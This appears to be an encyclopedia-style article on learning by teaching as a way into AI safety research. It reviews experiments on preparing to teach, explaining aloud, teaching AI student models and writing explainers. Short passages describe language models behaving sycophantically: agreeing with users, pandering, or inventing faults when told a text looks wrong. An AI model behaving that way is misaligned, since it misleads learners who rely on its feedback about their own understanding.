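# Learning by teaching as a way into AI safety research

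## Where the advice comes from and what experiments show

Learning by teaching means improving one's understanding of a subject by preparing to teach it, explaining it, or answering questions about it. Schools use it in peer tutoring and small-group work, and psychologists have run experiments on it for about half a century. People who want to enter AI safety, the field of research on preventing harm from AI systems, often hear the advice to teach what they are learning.

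The advice takes three forms. A newcomer can explain an idea aloud, to someone else or alone. They can write an explainer, a clearer account of other people's research. (AI safety forums call this a "distillation", a word that also names an unrelated method of training a small model on a larger one's outputs.) Or they can facilitate a discussion group on an introductory course, which means keeping the conversation going and usually not lecturing.

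### Origins

The Stoic philosopher Seneca wrote in the first century that "While we teach, we learn." *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) quotes the line at the start of a review of the research. In a passage translated in *Learning for Later Teaching* (Renkl, 1995), the seventeenth-century educator Comenius argued that people who teach consolidate their knowledge by repeating it and also get the chance to go deeper into the subject. Psychologists still argue about how much each of these contributes to learning.

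A modern version is the Feynman technique, named after the physicist Richard Feynman. A learner explains a concept in plain words as if to a beginner, notes where the explanation breaks down, restudies that part and explains it again. Caltech's study guide *The Power of Teaching* sets out similar steps under Feynman's name, but credits them to study-skills material from two other universities and a 2021 book on teaching students how to learn.

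The advice often comes with the claim that people remember 90% of what they teach. The figure appears in a diagram called the learning pyramid, which gives each way of studying a round percentage, but nobody has produced an experiment that yielded those numbers. A fixed rate would be strange anyway, because how much people remember depends on the material, the test and how much time has passed. Experimenters measure whether one group of learners outscores another, and by how much.

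### Three stages of teaching

Teaching involves several activities, and what a tutor learns from tutoring could come from any of them. In 1980 the psychologists Bargh and Schul separated three stages: preparing to teach, explaining the material, and interacting with the learner, mainly by answering questions.

Bargh and Schul's first experiment tested the effect of preparing to teach, separately from teaching itself. *Expecting to Teach Affects Learning During Study of Expository Texts* (Guerrero and Wiley, 2021) describes the procedure. Everyone had 15 minutes to study a 660-word text. Some readers expected to teach its contents to another person without having the text in front of them, and the others expected multiple-choice questions. All of them then took the same test immediately, before any teaching. The readers who had expected to teach scored higher after Bargh and Schul adjusted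 for scores on a short warm-up text.

Many later researchers have used the same method, telling learners that they will teach and then testing them before they do. To study explaining by itself, researchers usually ask learners to record a video lecture or write an explanation for a fictitious student, who cannot help them by asking questions.

The three forms of the advice combine these stages differently. Someone who talks through a paper alone explains it, perhaps after a little preparation. Someone who writes an explainer prepares a great deal but gets questions late, if at all. A facilitator prepares and takes questions but may explain little.

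### Why teaching might help

The simplest proposal is that people may be motivated to study harder when somebody else will depend on them. In 1984 Benware and Deci gave students a 25-page article on brain functioning to read at home over a two-week break. Students who expected to teach it did no better on rote questions than students who expected an exam, but they did better on questions meant to test conceptual understanding and reported more interest and enjoyment. But the gain in motivation has been hard to reproduce. Keiichi Kobayashi's *Interactivity* (2019) cites several studies that looked for it without finding it.

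Fiorella puts more weight on organising and integrating. On this account, learners make sense of a text by selecting the important parts, arranging them into a structure and connecting them with what they already know, and expecting to explain the text gives them a reason to do this. An experiment by Nestojko and colleagues fits this account well. Students had nine minutes with a 1,300-word textbook passage about the brain, then did a distracting task and took a fill-in-the-blank test. Those who had expected to teach did better than the others on the main points but no better on the details.

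Explaining from memory is also retrieval practice, which means recalling material instead of rereading it, and this strengthens memory whether or not anyone is listening. Koh and colleagues argued in 2018 that retrieval accounts for the whole benefit of explaining, which would make it essential to explain without notes. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2022) compared the evidence on explaining with the evidence on plain recall. Results are usually given as effect sizes, written g or d, which state the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. In some studies the two activities did not differ reliably, with effects between −0.47 and 0.28. In others explaining did better, by 0.36 to 1.10. Retrieval probably accounts for part of the benefit, but these last results suggest that it doesn't account for all of it.

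Starting to explain something and stalling can show learners what they don't understand. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning‑by‑Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, report several studies in which explaining helped learners judge their own understanding more accurately. Timing also seems to matter. In one of their experiments, students who paused partway through a lesson on combustion engines to explain it on video later recalled more than students who explained only at the end. Better monitoring of their own understanding accounted for part of the difference, presumably because they still had study time left to fix the gaps they had noticed. The students who paused did no better on a transfer test, which asks learners to apply what they learned to new problems.

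The last candidate is the sense of an audience. Explaining to someone else means guessing what that person knows and supplying the rest, so a speaker may add examples and connections that would not come up in private study. An audience also raises arousal, and Lachner and colleagues expect moderate arousal to help learning and high arousal to harm it. Their review includes an unpublished experiment in which students recorded a video for a real student. Those who recorded the video were more aroused than students who restudied the material, and they did worse on the transfer test (d = 0.70).

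Thinking more deliberately about the audience has not produced a clear gain either. Kobayashi (2023), in *Anticipating Potential Tutees' Failures in Understanding*, had 88 undergraduates prepare to explain a statistical formula, and asked half of them to first predict where a high-school student would get stuck. The two groups' comprehension scores did not differ reliably. The group that made predictions did better only after Kobayashi adjusted for how much of the text the students' notes covered and how many of their own ideas they added.

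Most of these mechanisms could operate together, and few experiments separate their effects. In *Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?*, Kobayashi (2020) concluded that the evidence best supports two of them: learners construct knowledge as they prepare and teach, and they monitor their own understanding more closely. Kobayashi judged the evidence for motivation and retrieval to be limited or mixed.

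### Knowledge-telling and knowledge-building

The benefits of teaching are not automatic. Roscoe and Chi studied what tutors say and found that people asked to explain tend to do knowledge-telling, in which they restate or summarise the source and draw few inferences of their own. The alternative is knowledge-building, in which explainers check their own understanding, draw inferences and link the material to what they already know.

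Suppose a newcomer is explaining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Going through the training steps in the order the paper gives them would be knowledge-telling. Knowledge-building might start when the newcomer asks a question they find they can't answer, such as what the model learns if the judges prefer confident mistakes.

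How students explain material can matter more than whether anyone is listening. In a 2008 experiment, Roscoe and Chi had university students study a text on the human eye. Students who then explained the material to themselves, with no audience in mind, understood it far better than those who tutored a peer (d = 1.13) or recorded a video lecture (d = 1.64). Lachner and colleagues attribute the self-explainers' advantage over the video lecturers to more knowledge-building and monitoring. None of the students knew while studying that they would have to teach, which also matters.

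Small changes to the task can shift people towards knowledge-building. Fiorella and Kuhlmann asked students to record a lecture on the respiratory system, and some of them drew diagrams as they talked. The students who drew elaborated more in their explanations than those who only talked, and they did better on a transfer test a week later (d = 0.59).

### How large the benefit is

*Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2019), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, gives the standard estimates. The average effect was g = 0.35 for preparing to teach and 0.56 for preparing and then teaching. If scores are normally distributed, the average learner who prepared to teach would score at about the 64th percentile of the comparison group, and the average learner who also taught at about the 71st.

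The comparison group studied without expecting to teach. Fiorella describes these learners as preparing for a test, which is accurate for most of the experiments on texts. The figures therefore mostly compare teaching with ordinary exam study, a more demanding baseline than casual reading.

Results vary a lot around these averages. Kobayashi's later paper on anticipating learners' difficulties gives the first estimate a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.44. It attributes about three-quarters of the variation between results to real differences among the studies and the rest to chance. A smaller analysis of Japanese students alone found an effect of 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

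Some of the variation is related to whom the learner expects to teach. In the *Interactivity* paper, Kobayashi separated the data on face-to-face teaching from the data on teaching through a video or written text. Kobayashi (2024) then pooled 39 studies to test whether explaining still helps people who did not study expecting to teach.

| What learners did | Compared with | g | Percentile of the average learner | Source |
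|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to teach at a distance | Studying without expecting to teach | 0.27 | 61st | Kobayashi, 2019 |
| Prepared to teach face to face | Studying without expecting to teach | 0.50 | 69th | Kobayashi, 2019 |
| Prepared, then taught at a distance | Studying without expecting to teach | 0.48 | 68th | Kobayashi, 2019 |
| Prepared, then taught face to face | Studying without expecting to teach | 0.84 | 80th | Kobayashi, 2019 |
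| Taught without having expected to | Studying without expecting to teach | −0.02 | 49th | Kobayashi, 2024 |
| Taught after expecting to | Studying without expecting to teach | 0.48 | 68th | Kobayashi, 2024 |
| Taught after expecting to | Expecting to teach but not doing it | 0.38 | 65th | Kobayashi, 2024 |

The figure of −0.02 matters most in practice because it means that learners who studied for their own purposes, and only afterwards had to explain the material, gained nothing on average. Learners who expected to teach and then did so gained more than those who expected to teach but never did, so preparation alone cannot account for the benefit. For someone reading AI safety papers, this suggests choosing an audience before opening the paper, since deciding to explain it after finishing may be too late.

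The 0.84 for face-to-face teaching deserves more caution. It rests on four comparisons, and comparing it with other figures means comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. Kobayashi knew of only two experiments that tested face-to-face teaching directly against video, and face-to-face teaching did better in both.

### When preparing to teach does not help

Renkl's experiment is the best-known failure to find a benefit from expecting to teach. Thirty-six new education students at the University of Munich spent 25 minutes on worked examples in probability. Half expected to explain similar problems to a novice afterwards, and half expected to solve them. The students who expected to explain studied more carefully, spending 181 seconds on each example compared with 140 in the other group. They also reported less intrinsic motivation and somewhat more anxiety.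 The two groups scored almost the same on the final test, 11.28 and 11.22.

The small size of Renkl's study is a plainer explanation for the missing benefit than anxiety, which Fiorella suggests cancelled it. With 18 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.65 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a true effect of 0.35. Renkl tested the anxiety explanation, and the data did not support it. Adjusting for anxiety left the result essentially unchanged. Students who worried more did learn less, but expecting to teach had not made students worry more.

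Another limit concerns what learners think an explanation is. In *Does Metacognitive Knowledge About Explanation Moderate the Effect of Explanation Expectancy?*, Fukaya (2013) told some eighth-grade students that they would have to explain a text to another person. According to Fukaya's own summary, expecting to explain went with low comprehension scores, but only among students with little inclination to elaborate and organize a passage when explaining it. Fiorella's chapter presents the outcome as a gain confined to students inclined to elaborate, rather than a loss among the others.

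The pattern may not be reliable. A second experiment in *Effects of explanation expectancy on text comprehension* (Fukaya, 2014) found neither this difference between learners nor any overall effect of expecting to explain. Fukaya then pooled seven reports covering 289 people, found an average effect of 0.51 with a wide confidence interval (0.10 to 0.91), and attributed the conflicting results to small samples. It is still plausible that someone who takes explaining to mean summarising will get little from the exercise, but the experiments do not establish that only habitual elaborators gain.

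### From a ten-minute lesson to a research field

Researchers in this area have most often reused a text of about 530 words on the Doppler effect, which Fiorella and Mayer gave students ten minutes to read. Delayed tests usually come a week later, and the evidence on whether the benefit of preparing to teach lasts even that long is mixed. Fiorella and Mayer found that it lasted only if the students had also taught the lesson, whereas Guerrero and Wiley found that it did last. None of these experiments followed learners through anything like learning a research field, which takes months and involves a long, partly self-chosen reading list, papers that disagree, and ideas that come back in new settings.

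Kobayashi warns against applying the estimates from artificial settings directly to teaching outside the laboratory. There, people may know their learners better, feel more responsible for them and teach repeatedly, all of which might increase the benefit. Kobayashi also acknowledges that having a live learner may matter less for adults than for children.

The material also differs. A text for an experiment has to be clear enough for students to understand unaided, and Kobayashi suspects that this clarity limits learning, because students who have just followed a good explanation see little reason to change it. Research papers are seldom that clear. To explain one to a beginner, a newcomer has to choose what matters, reorder it and add missing background, and this kind of processing seems to produce the benefit. The newcomer can also get the paper wrong. An experimenter knows the right answers,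 but someone explaining a new paper to a friend may have nobody around who could spot the mistake.

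## Explaining a concept aloud to a person or an AI model

Explaining aloud is the easiest of the three forms to start, because it needs only a paper and a listener. The procedure below builds on the Feynman technique and adds what experiments suggest about audience, notes and drawing.

1. Before opening the paper, decide who will hear the explanation, and study with that person in mind.
2. Put the paper and any notes out of reach.
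3. Explain the idea aloud from memory, drawing it on a blank page at the same time.
4. Take the listener's questions. With no listener, ask "why" and "how" at each step.
5. Write down every point where the explanation stalled, went vague or left a question unanswered.
6. Go back to the source for those points.
7. Explain the whole idea again, still without notes.

Each experiment behind this procedure tested one or two of its steps, so there is better evidence for the individual steps than for the full procedure.

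### Evidence for the steps

The first step follows from the finding that people who explain something without having expected to do so gain nothing on average. The evidence for then giving the explanation comes largely from Fiorella and Mayer's studies using a lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source approaches or recedes. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (Fiorella, 2013) reports four experiments in which students studied a paper lesson expecting either to take a test or to teach, and some then recorded a video lecture. On an immediate test, students who had prepared to teach outscored those who had prepared for a test (d = 0.59 and 0.55), and giving the lecture added nothing. A week later, students who had lectured scored well above those who had only prepared (d = 0.79 and 0.90), and preparation alone no longer helped.

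Extra study time does not explain the benefit of lecturing, because in the delayed experiment in *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching* (Fiorella and Mayer, 2014), the students who did not lecture got additional study time instead. The delay matters in practice because a learner who tests their memory right after explaining may well decide that explaining was a waste of effort.

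Koh and colleagues' 2018 experiment is the reason for explaining without notes. *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective* (Jarrett, 2018) describes how the researchers gave 124 students ten minutes to study a text on the Doppler effect and told them all to expect to teach it without notes. For the next five minutes, one group lectured to a camera from memory, another lectured word for word from a script, a third wrote down everything they could recall, and a fourth did multiplication. A week later, the students took a surprise test with six questions that required written explanations. Those who had lectured from memory scored higher than the script readers and the multiplication group, but about the same as those who had written down what they remembered.

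The group with notes read out a script, which is much more passive than glancing at an outline. So although people often cite the experiment as a comparison of teaching with and without notes, it doesn't show whether a few headings on a card would do any harm. Jarrett points out that the recall group had also studied expecting to teach, which may have helped them keep up with the group that taught without notes.

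The main evidence on drawing comes from *Creating Drawings Enhances Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella and Kuhlmann, 2020), in which 120 students studied a lesson on the human respiratory system and then explained it on video, drew it on video, did both at once, or restudied it. A week later, all three teaching groups outscored the restudy group. Students who explained and drew together did best, while those who only explained scored about the same as those who only drew.

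*Enhancing Learning by Teaching with Learner-Generated Drawings* (Kuhlmann, 2018), an earlier thesis with the same design, suggests that drawing helps because it holds the parts of a system on paper, which frees the speaker to work out how they connect. The extra elaboration that came with drawing accounted for part of its advantage. Speakers seem to need this help, since in a peer-tutoring study Kuhlmann cites, knowledge-building appeared in only 6% of explanations, even though the tutors had a peer who could ask questions.

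Drawing the diagram from scratch is probably better than talking over the paper's own figure. In a 2025 study by Russ and colleagues, summarised by the LEAD Graduate School & Research Network at the University of Tübingen, science students explained a lesson to a fictitious peer. Those who drew as they spoke understood the material better straight afterwards than those who spoke over a ready-made visual, though the benefit was hard to maintain over time. Both drawing studies used science lessons with something physical to draw. The method should work about as well for a training loop or a network's layers, but it may not for an argument about whether a model might hide its goals.

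The evidence for speaking instead of typing is weaker. Fiorella reviews an experiment by Hoogerheide and colleagues in which students who explained reasoning problems on video learned more than students who restudied, while students who explained in writing did not. However, the spoken and written groups did not differ reliably. Jacob and colleagues found an advantage for speech only when the text was complex, so speaking may help people working through research papers. In a later experiment, they had students type explanations into a chat box to make the audience feel more real, but this did not improve learning.

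Tutors who answer questions tend to learn more than those who only lecture. Questions also expose gaps in understanding that a fluent speaker can skip over without noticing. The last three steps depend on having time to repair those gaps, and the students who paused partway through the combustion-engine lesson had that time.

### Material that gains little from explaining

Some material contains little to explain. *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 208 participants learned invented facts by either explaining them to themselves or rereading them. Self-explanation did no better than rereading, whether the test came immediately or two weeks later.

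Among correct explanations, the number of inferences predicted test scores, but the number of paraphrases did not. This fits the distinction between knowledge-building and knowledge-telling, but it is only a correlation, and people who understood the facts better may have found it easier to make inferences. The participants also had no audience in mind, so the experiment didn't test teaching directly. Invented facts are an extreme case because a learner has no earlier knowledge to connect them to. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are names, dates and which organisation published what. For these, a newcomer might as well practise recall and save explaining for ideas with some internal logic.

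### Swapping explanations with a partner

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, builds much of the procedure into a group exercise. Its *Teach-swap-explain* gives an example from the AI alignment course. Before the session, each participant picks a case in which an AI system did something its designers had not intended. They work out what the designers wanted, what goal the designers specified, and what the system did. Then they decide whether the failure was outer misalignment, meaning the training reward was flawed, or inner misalignment, meaning the system learned a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

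In the session, the facilitator pairs people who studied different cases. One partner teaches for seven minutes while the other asks questions, and then they swap. Afterwards, a few participants explain their partner's case to the whole group. BlueDot encourages people to sketch or share a diagram as they talk, and estimates that seven minutes is enough time for three or four points.

The design has several strengths. Everyone studies knowing that they will teach, and everyone teaches live. The listener also has a reason to press for clarity, since they may have to repeat the explanation in front of others. But a partner who has not read the case will usually miss factual errors, though they can notice contradictions. Two people studying on their own could reduce this risk by reading each other's source after the swap and marking what the explanation got wrong.

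BlueDot Impact reports that the exercise consistently gets high ratings and seems particularly effective. It supports this with general principles from learning science but gives no test scores. The ratings show that participants like the exercise, but its effect on their learning is unmeasured.

### Asking an AI model to mark an explanation

A newcomer without a partner can explain the concept to an AI model. The model can either compare the explanation with a reliable text and list the errors, or play a beginner who needs the idea explained.

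In September 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda advised people entering mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to explain its core techniques to an AI model. The learner gives the model a survey paper on the field to consult, describes each technique in their own words, asks for feedback and repeats this until the description is right. Nanda also advises telling the model that someone else wrote the description and that it looks wrong, to counter sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

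This is a practitioner's advice and not an experimental result, but it addresses a weakness of explaining to friends, who may know no more than the speaker. The survey matters as much as the pretence, because a learner can ask which passage supports each correction and read it instead of taking the model's word. This check matters most when the learner has told the model that the text looks wrong, since a model that tends to agree with its user may then find faults that are not there. Nanda also says that the learner should be able to code the technique on a small model, and favourable feedback is no substitute for that.

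### Teaching an AI model that plays the student

A model that has already learned a subject has difficulty playing a beginner. Baidya and Pandey (2025), in *Teach2Learn*, report that a model simply instructed to act as a student often asks leading questions, so the person teaching follows its cues instead of working out an explanation. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model playing a novice drifts towards expert answers. In *Teach AI How to Code* (2023), 15 novice programmers taught a version of ChatGPT that played the student, but they did not go beyond knowledge-telling, or stating what they already knew. The researchers concluded that the model needed limits on its knowledge and should ask "why" and "how" questions.

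The most informative controlled comparison is *Who You Explain To Matters* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 96 adults 15 minutes to study supply and demand, then 20 minutes to apply it to a problem about the US postal service while discussing it with an AI model. The model played a novice for a quarter of the participants, and for others it played a collaborative peer or a challenger who questioned their reasoning. In the control group, it only acknowledged each message and invited additions.

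Scores on an immediate 20-question test did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.21), but with 24 people each, the groups may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Participants also found out the model's role only after studying, could reread the lesson while explaining it, and took no delayed test. All three features would tend to hide a benefit if teaching an AI student works the way Fiorella and Mayer's results suggest.

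People talking to the novice or the challenger wrote about 350 words on average, compared with fewer than 200 in the other two groups. Those teaching the novice went back to the lesson more often and felt more pressure than those talking to the peer. But Xu and colleagues counted only one message in which they commented on the limits of their own understanding, compared with 18 from the group that faced the challenger.

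Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, studied 36 computer science students who each taught an AI model one topic and then had a model tutor them on another. The topics came from the students' current courses and included neural networks and transformers. Students admitted a gap in their knowledge or showed openness to correction in about 10% of their messages when teaching, compared with 24% when being tutored. Everyone taught first, so the order may have affected this difference. Results from a quiz were inconclusive about which method helped students learn more.

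Someone in the role of teacher may therefore be less willing to admit doubt, and the purpose of the fifth step is to notice doubt. A learner who wants to find gaps in their understanding seems likely to do better with a model that challenges their explanation than with one that thanks them for it.

Other studies give more favourable results, but their comparisons are weaker. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT*, had 20 students guide ChatGPT through a chess-based programming puzzle while 21 others wrote the code themselves. The students who taught scored higher on a 15-point knowledge test (11.86 against 10.53, adjusted for earlier scores). When both groups later outlined their own solutions, the teaching group's outlines were clearer but no more correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT produced working code too readily, so the students who taught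 it got little practice at finding bugs. The control group had no conversation and no AI model, so the gain may not have come from teaching.

*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) found that language learners remembered words better three and seven days after explaining them to a model than after studying without one. The study had only ten participants, and one, who found the sessions stressful, did far worse with the model.

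Several of these studies also show that feeling you have learned is a poor guide to whether you have. Baidya and Pandey used their AI student in two programming classes, where 76% and 64% of those who answered the follow-up survey felt that they understood the topic better. Average scores went from 57 to 68 in one class and from 44 to 43 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. In Xu and colleagues' study, participants who talked to the peer or the challenger felt more competent than the control group but scored no higher. One person said of the peer, "I felt like I was being pandered to." BlueDot's ratings should be read with caution for the same reason.

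Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, and Xu, Arun and Uchida and their colleagues all used GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, and may stay in character better and ask sharper questions. They would still be less likely than a real beginner to misunderstand something in a way that surprises the person explaining it.

### A worked example: activation patching

Activation patching is one of the techniques on Nanda's list. A researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity on one input with the activity from another input, and sees how the output changes. Suppose a newcomer has read about it and has to explain it to a friend who knows a little programming.

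A newcomer giving a knowledge-telling explanation might say that the researcher runs the model on two prompts and saves its internal activity each time. The researcher then copies one piece of the activity from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. If it changes a lot, that piece was important. This is roughly right, but the newcomer could have produced it by rearranging the sentences of a tutorial.

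Knowledge-building could begin with the friend asking what "important" means, or why the method needs two prompts. To answer, the newcomer reaches for a concrete pair:

- "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to"
- "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to"

A small language model such as GPT-2 Small should continue the first prompt with "Mary" and the second with "John". The prompts have the same length and differ only in the third name, which determines the answer, so any difference in the model's activity must come from that name. Two unrelated prompts would differ in so many ways that a change in the output would be hard to interpret.

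At each word, the model has a running list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. The newcomer can now predict what would happen if they copied the whole list at one word from the second run into the first. The result should depend on which word they choose and the layer at which they copy the list.

| Where the newcomer makes the copy | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
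| The third name | Output switches to that of the second prompt | No change |
| The final word, "to" | No change | Output switches to that of the second prompt |

Each entry follows from how the model works. Before the first layer, copying the third name turns the first prompt into the second, while copying "to" replaces a word with itself. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the list at "to" alone, so what is at the third name no longer affects the prediction.

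A few lines of code can check all four entries. If one fails, either the code has a bug or the newcomer has misunderstood the technique, and either is worth finding out before the second explanation. The layers in between are more interesting because the results there depend on what this particular model has learned. Information about the third name has to reach the final word somewhere in these layers. The newcomer can write down a guess at which layer, then repeat the copy at every layer and plot the results.

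The friend might then ask whether the model stores the answer at the layer where the output switches. The experiment does not establish this, though it is a natural reading of the plot. The copy replaced everything the model was carrying at that word, so the result shows only that something in it made the difference for this pair of prompts. To find out more, the newcomer would have to copy smaller pieces and try other sentences.

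## Writing an explainer of someone else's research

A written explainer takes far longer than a spoken explanation, but it lasts and strangers can use it. People in AI safety recommend writing one because it helps readers and teaches the writer. They often don't separate these aims, although an explainer can easily achieve one without the other.

### The case for explainers

The best-known argument for writing explainers is that they save readers work. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) call the effort of making an idea understandable "interpretive labor." If the person presenting an idea skips this work, every reader has to do it, and a field that keeps skipping it builds up research debt. The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah and others founded to publish clear explanations of machine learning. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes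 machine learning as a field that was rapidly producing new methods without authoritative sources to explain them.

In a group of N researchers who all want to understand each other's work, each person spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours studying each other person's. Each researcher's total is roughly a + bN hours, so b matters more as the group grows. If each of 50 researchers spent ten more hours on their explanation, and this saved every reader an hour, each researcher would spend 49 fewer hours reading.

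Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which takes as much creativity and deep understanding as new research. They conclude that a field can't leave explaining to less skilled non-experts. But they also remark that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. That gives a newcomer a reason to try writing an explainer, though it doesn't give anyone else a reason to read it.

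Distill went on hiatus in July 2021. The following April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar case for AI safety in *Call For Distillers*. Wentworth thought that many technical researchers explained their work poorly, and that even those who did it well lost a lot of time to it. One of Wentworth's own posts came out about two months after the rough mathematics was ready. The proposal was for some people to specialise in explaining, either independently, using published work, or alongside a researcher whose current thinking they would write up. Wentworth expected a shortage of these skills:

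- inventing intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument
- finding the core intuitive story in the argument
- conveying technical intuitions clearly in words and drawings
- doing most of the work of closing the gap, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to
- writing decent things quickly and often (for people working alongside a researcher), or managing with little help (for independent writers)

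The first two skills require knowledge-building, because the writer has to produce something that isn't in the source. They are also the best reason to expect the writer to learn anything from writing an explainer.

Much of the work, however, may come after the writer has understood the idea. One person reported spending about three days on an explainer of a post by Wentworth, but only two or three hours of that on understanding the mathematics. The explainer also took about two hours of Wentworth's time, and the writer was still dissatisfied with it. This is a single case, and the writer evidently knew enough mathematics to follow the original quickly. A newcomer would probably spend a larger share of the time on understanding, but would still benefit from noticing when the remaining work helps only the reader.

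### What experiments on writing found

Explaining in writing has done worse in experiments than explaining aloud. In *Learning by writing explanations*, Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021) had students write an explanation for a fictitious student, write one for themselves, write down what they remembered, or do a control activity. In a laboratory experiment with 147 students, neither kind of explaining helped. In a field experiment where 50 students each tried more than one activity, only explaining to themselves beat the control conditions on transfer, and it also beat explaining to the fictitious student.

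Lachner and colleagues then pooled their results with earlier ones and found that explaining to someone else had an average effect of g = 0.22 on conceptual knowledge. The effect was larger for speech than for writing. Kobayashi's 2019 meta-analysis found an effect more than twice as large, 0.48, for people who prepared and then taught at a distance.

Hoogerheide and colleagues' 2016 experiment on reasoning problems is less decisive, because the benefits over restudying (0.43 for video and 0.19 for writing) did not differ reliably from each other. Lachner and colleagues' 2018 study suggests that speaking and writing may help in different ways. According to Fiorella's summary, written explanations tended to be better organised and contributed to conceptual understanding, while spoken ones tended to be more elaborate and contributed to transfer. A newcomer might therefore benefit from talking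 an idea through before writing about it.

Writing's weaker results have two main explanations. A writer has to compose sentences while also building a structure and guessing what the reader knows, which may overload working memory. The reader may also feel less real than a listener. Speakers address their audience more, with words such as "I" and "you", and this partly explained the advantage Jacob and colleagues found for speech with complex texts. In their later experiment, however, using a chat box did not make writing more effective.

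Explaining to yourself doesn't always work better than explaining to someone else. In an experiment by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, children who explained the solutions to pattern problems to their mothers did better on transfer problems than children who explained them to themselves (d = 0.70). The large advantage of self-explanation in Roscoe and Chi's experiment may be partly due to timing. Lachner and colleagues point out that the self-explainers explained throughout their study time, while the video lecturers explained only once, at the end. There is also some evidence that explaining from memory helps. When medical students studied four topics in different ways, those who explained the material to themselves in writing learned more if they also had to recall it (d = 0.70).

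All these tasks are much shorter than writing a real explainer, so the results may understate what a learner gains from spending weeks on one. In the typical experiment, a student writes one draft about a lesson they have just read, for a reader who never replies. Someone working on an explainer for two weeks goes back to the paper whenever they can't get a paragraph right. They find out what a reader misunderstood and may get corrections from the paper's author. Revision also reduces the load on working memory, because the writer can work out the idea in one draft and think about the reader in the next.

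But this is an extrapolation, and the extra weeks could also be spent on other work. A fair test would compare two weeks of writing with two weeks of something else, such as reproducing the paper's main result in code, and short experiments can't make that comparison.

### The 2022 contest and practicum

Wentworth's post inspired the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, to run a student contest that spring. *Open Thread 221* on the blog Astral Codex Ten advertised it as a call for comprehensible summaries of AI safety topics, with a first prize of $2,500. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. Two judges from a panel of five people who worked on alignment scored each entry on depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality, accessibility and overall impression.

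The organisers awarded 17 prizes. Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won one for an explainer of Wentworth's research on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agents that tend to emerge from processes such as evolution or training. The organiser asked Wentworth for feedback, then reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

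Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The expected number would be 12 if the judges' scores were unrelated and each judge had put about half of the entries above average. So the judges seem to have agreed somewhat, which is weak evidence that a single explainer is some indication of the writer's ability. The contest measured what entrants could do by the deadline, not how much they had learned by writing. The organiser mainly valued it as a way to find promising people, some of whom had no previous contact with the Berkeley group.

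A second project tried to teach the skill. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, from August 2022, describes a six-week course for groups of three or four people with a facilitator. Participants would spend the first week on what makes an explainer valuable, the second on how to structure and write one, and the third on understanding their chosen material. They would have a rough version by the end of week four and a full post by the end of week five, then spend the last week reviewing how their ideas about explaining had held up. The organisers admitted they were not sure what makes an explainer great.

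Under the organisers' plan, participants would discuss explainers for two weeks before starting on the material they would explain. One applicant found this opening too theoretical and suggested writing a short explainer in the first week, getting feedback and refining it. This seems right for people who want to learn the research as well as how to explain it.

### The writer's benefit and the reader's

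The strongest testimony for the method comes from a researcher who replied to Wentworth's post. They started in the field by spending a few months writing "unoriginal pedagogy", which they called a great way to learn. They also suspected that they had learned more by writing a more recent explanatory project than anyone would by reading it. But this person went on to do research, and people who spent months writing explainers and then gave up are less likely to leave a comment. It is also unknown what this researcher would have learned by spending the time differently.

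In a later review posted under *Call For Distillers*, a reader found some of the resulting explainers great but many "kinda meh", and said the word "distillation" in a title had begun to put them off. The reviewer thought it was reasonable to write an explainer while trying to understand something, but felt that most people doing so were not yet skilled and that the many weak explainers made the good ones harder to find. Another researcher wrote that most explainers on the forum, including many of their own, had helped the writer practise but were useless to most other people.

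The enthusiast and the critics mostly agree about learning. Their accounts conflict only if everyone who writes an explainer also publishes it, which contests and courses that end in a post encourage. The writer probably gets most of the benefit from drafting and correcting, but publishing a weak post wastes readers' time.

A critic objected to the whole approach in May 2022, arguing that prizes and encouragement work only if plenty of people can already explain things well, but hardly anyone can do so reliably and the skill is hard to learn alone. Wentworth broadly agreed and conceded that the call had not addressed the main bottleneck. But Wentworth thought good explainers were unusually easy to recognise, provided readers used what they had learned, since otherwise they might only feel that they had understood.

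### Starting from a hypothesis or an experiment

The weakness of an explainer as a learning exercise is that the paper already supplies a structure, so a tired writer can follow it section by section and slip into knowledge-telling. Holden Karnofsky's method, from the Cold Takes post *Learning by Writing*, makes that slip harder. Karnofsky picks a topic, reads about or discusses it a little, and then writes a defence of a hypothesis that is still "incredibly premature". Karnofsky then lists the weaknesses of the case, reads more about one subquestion, and revises the claim or switches sides. Karnofsky repeats this many times before asking others for feedback on a draft, and then keeps going.

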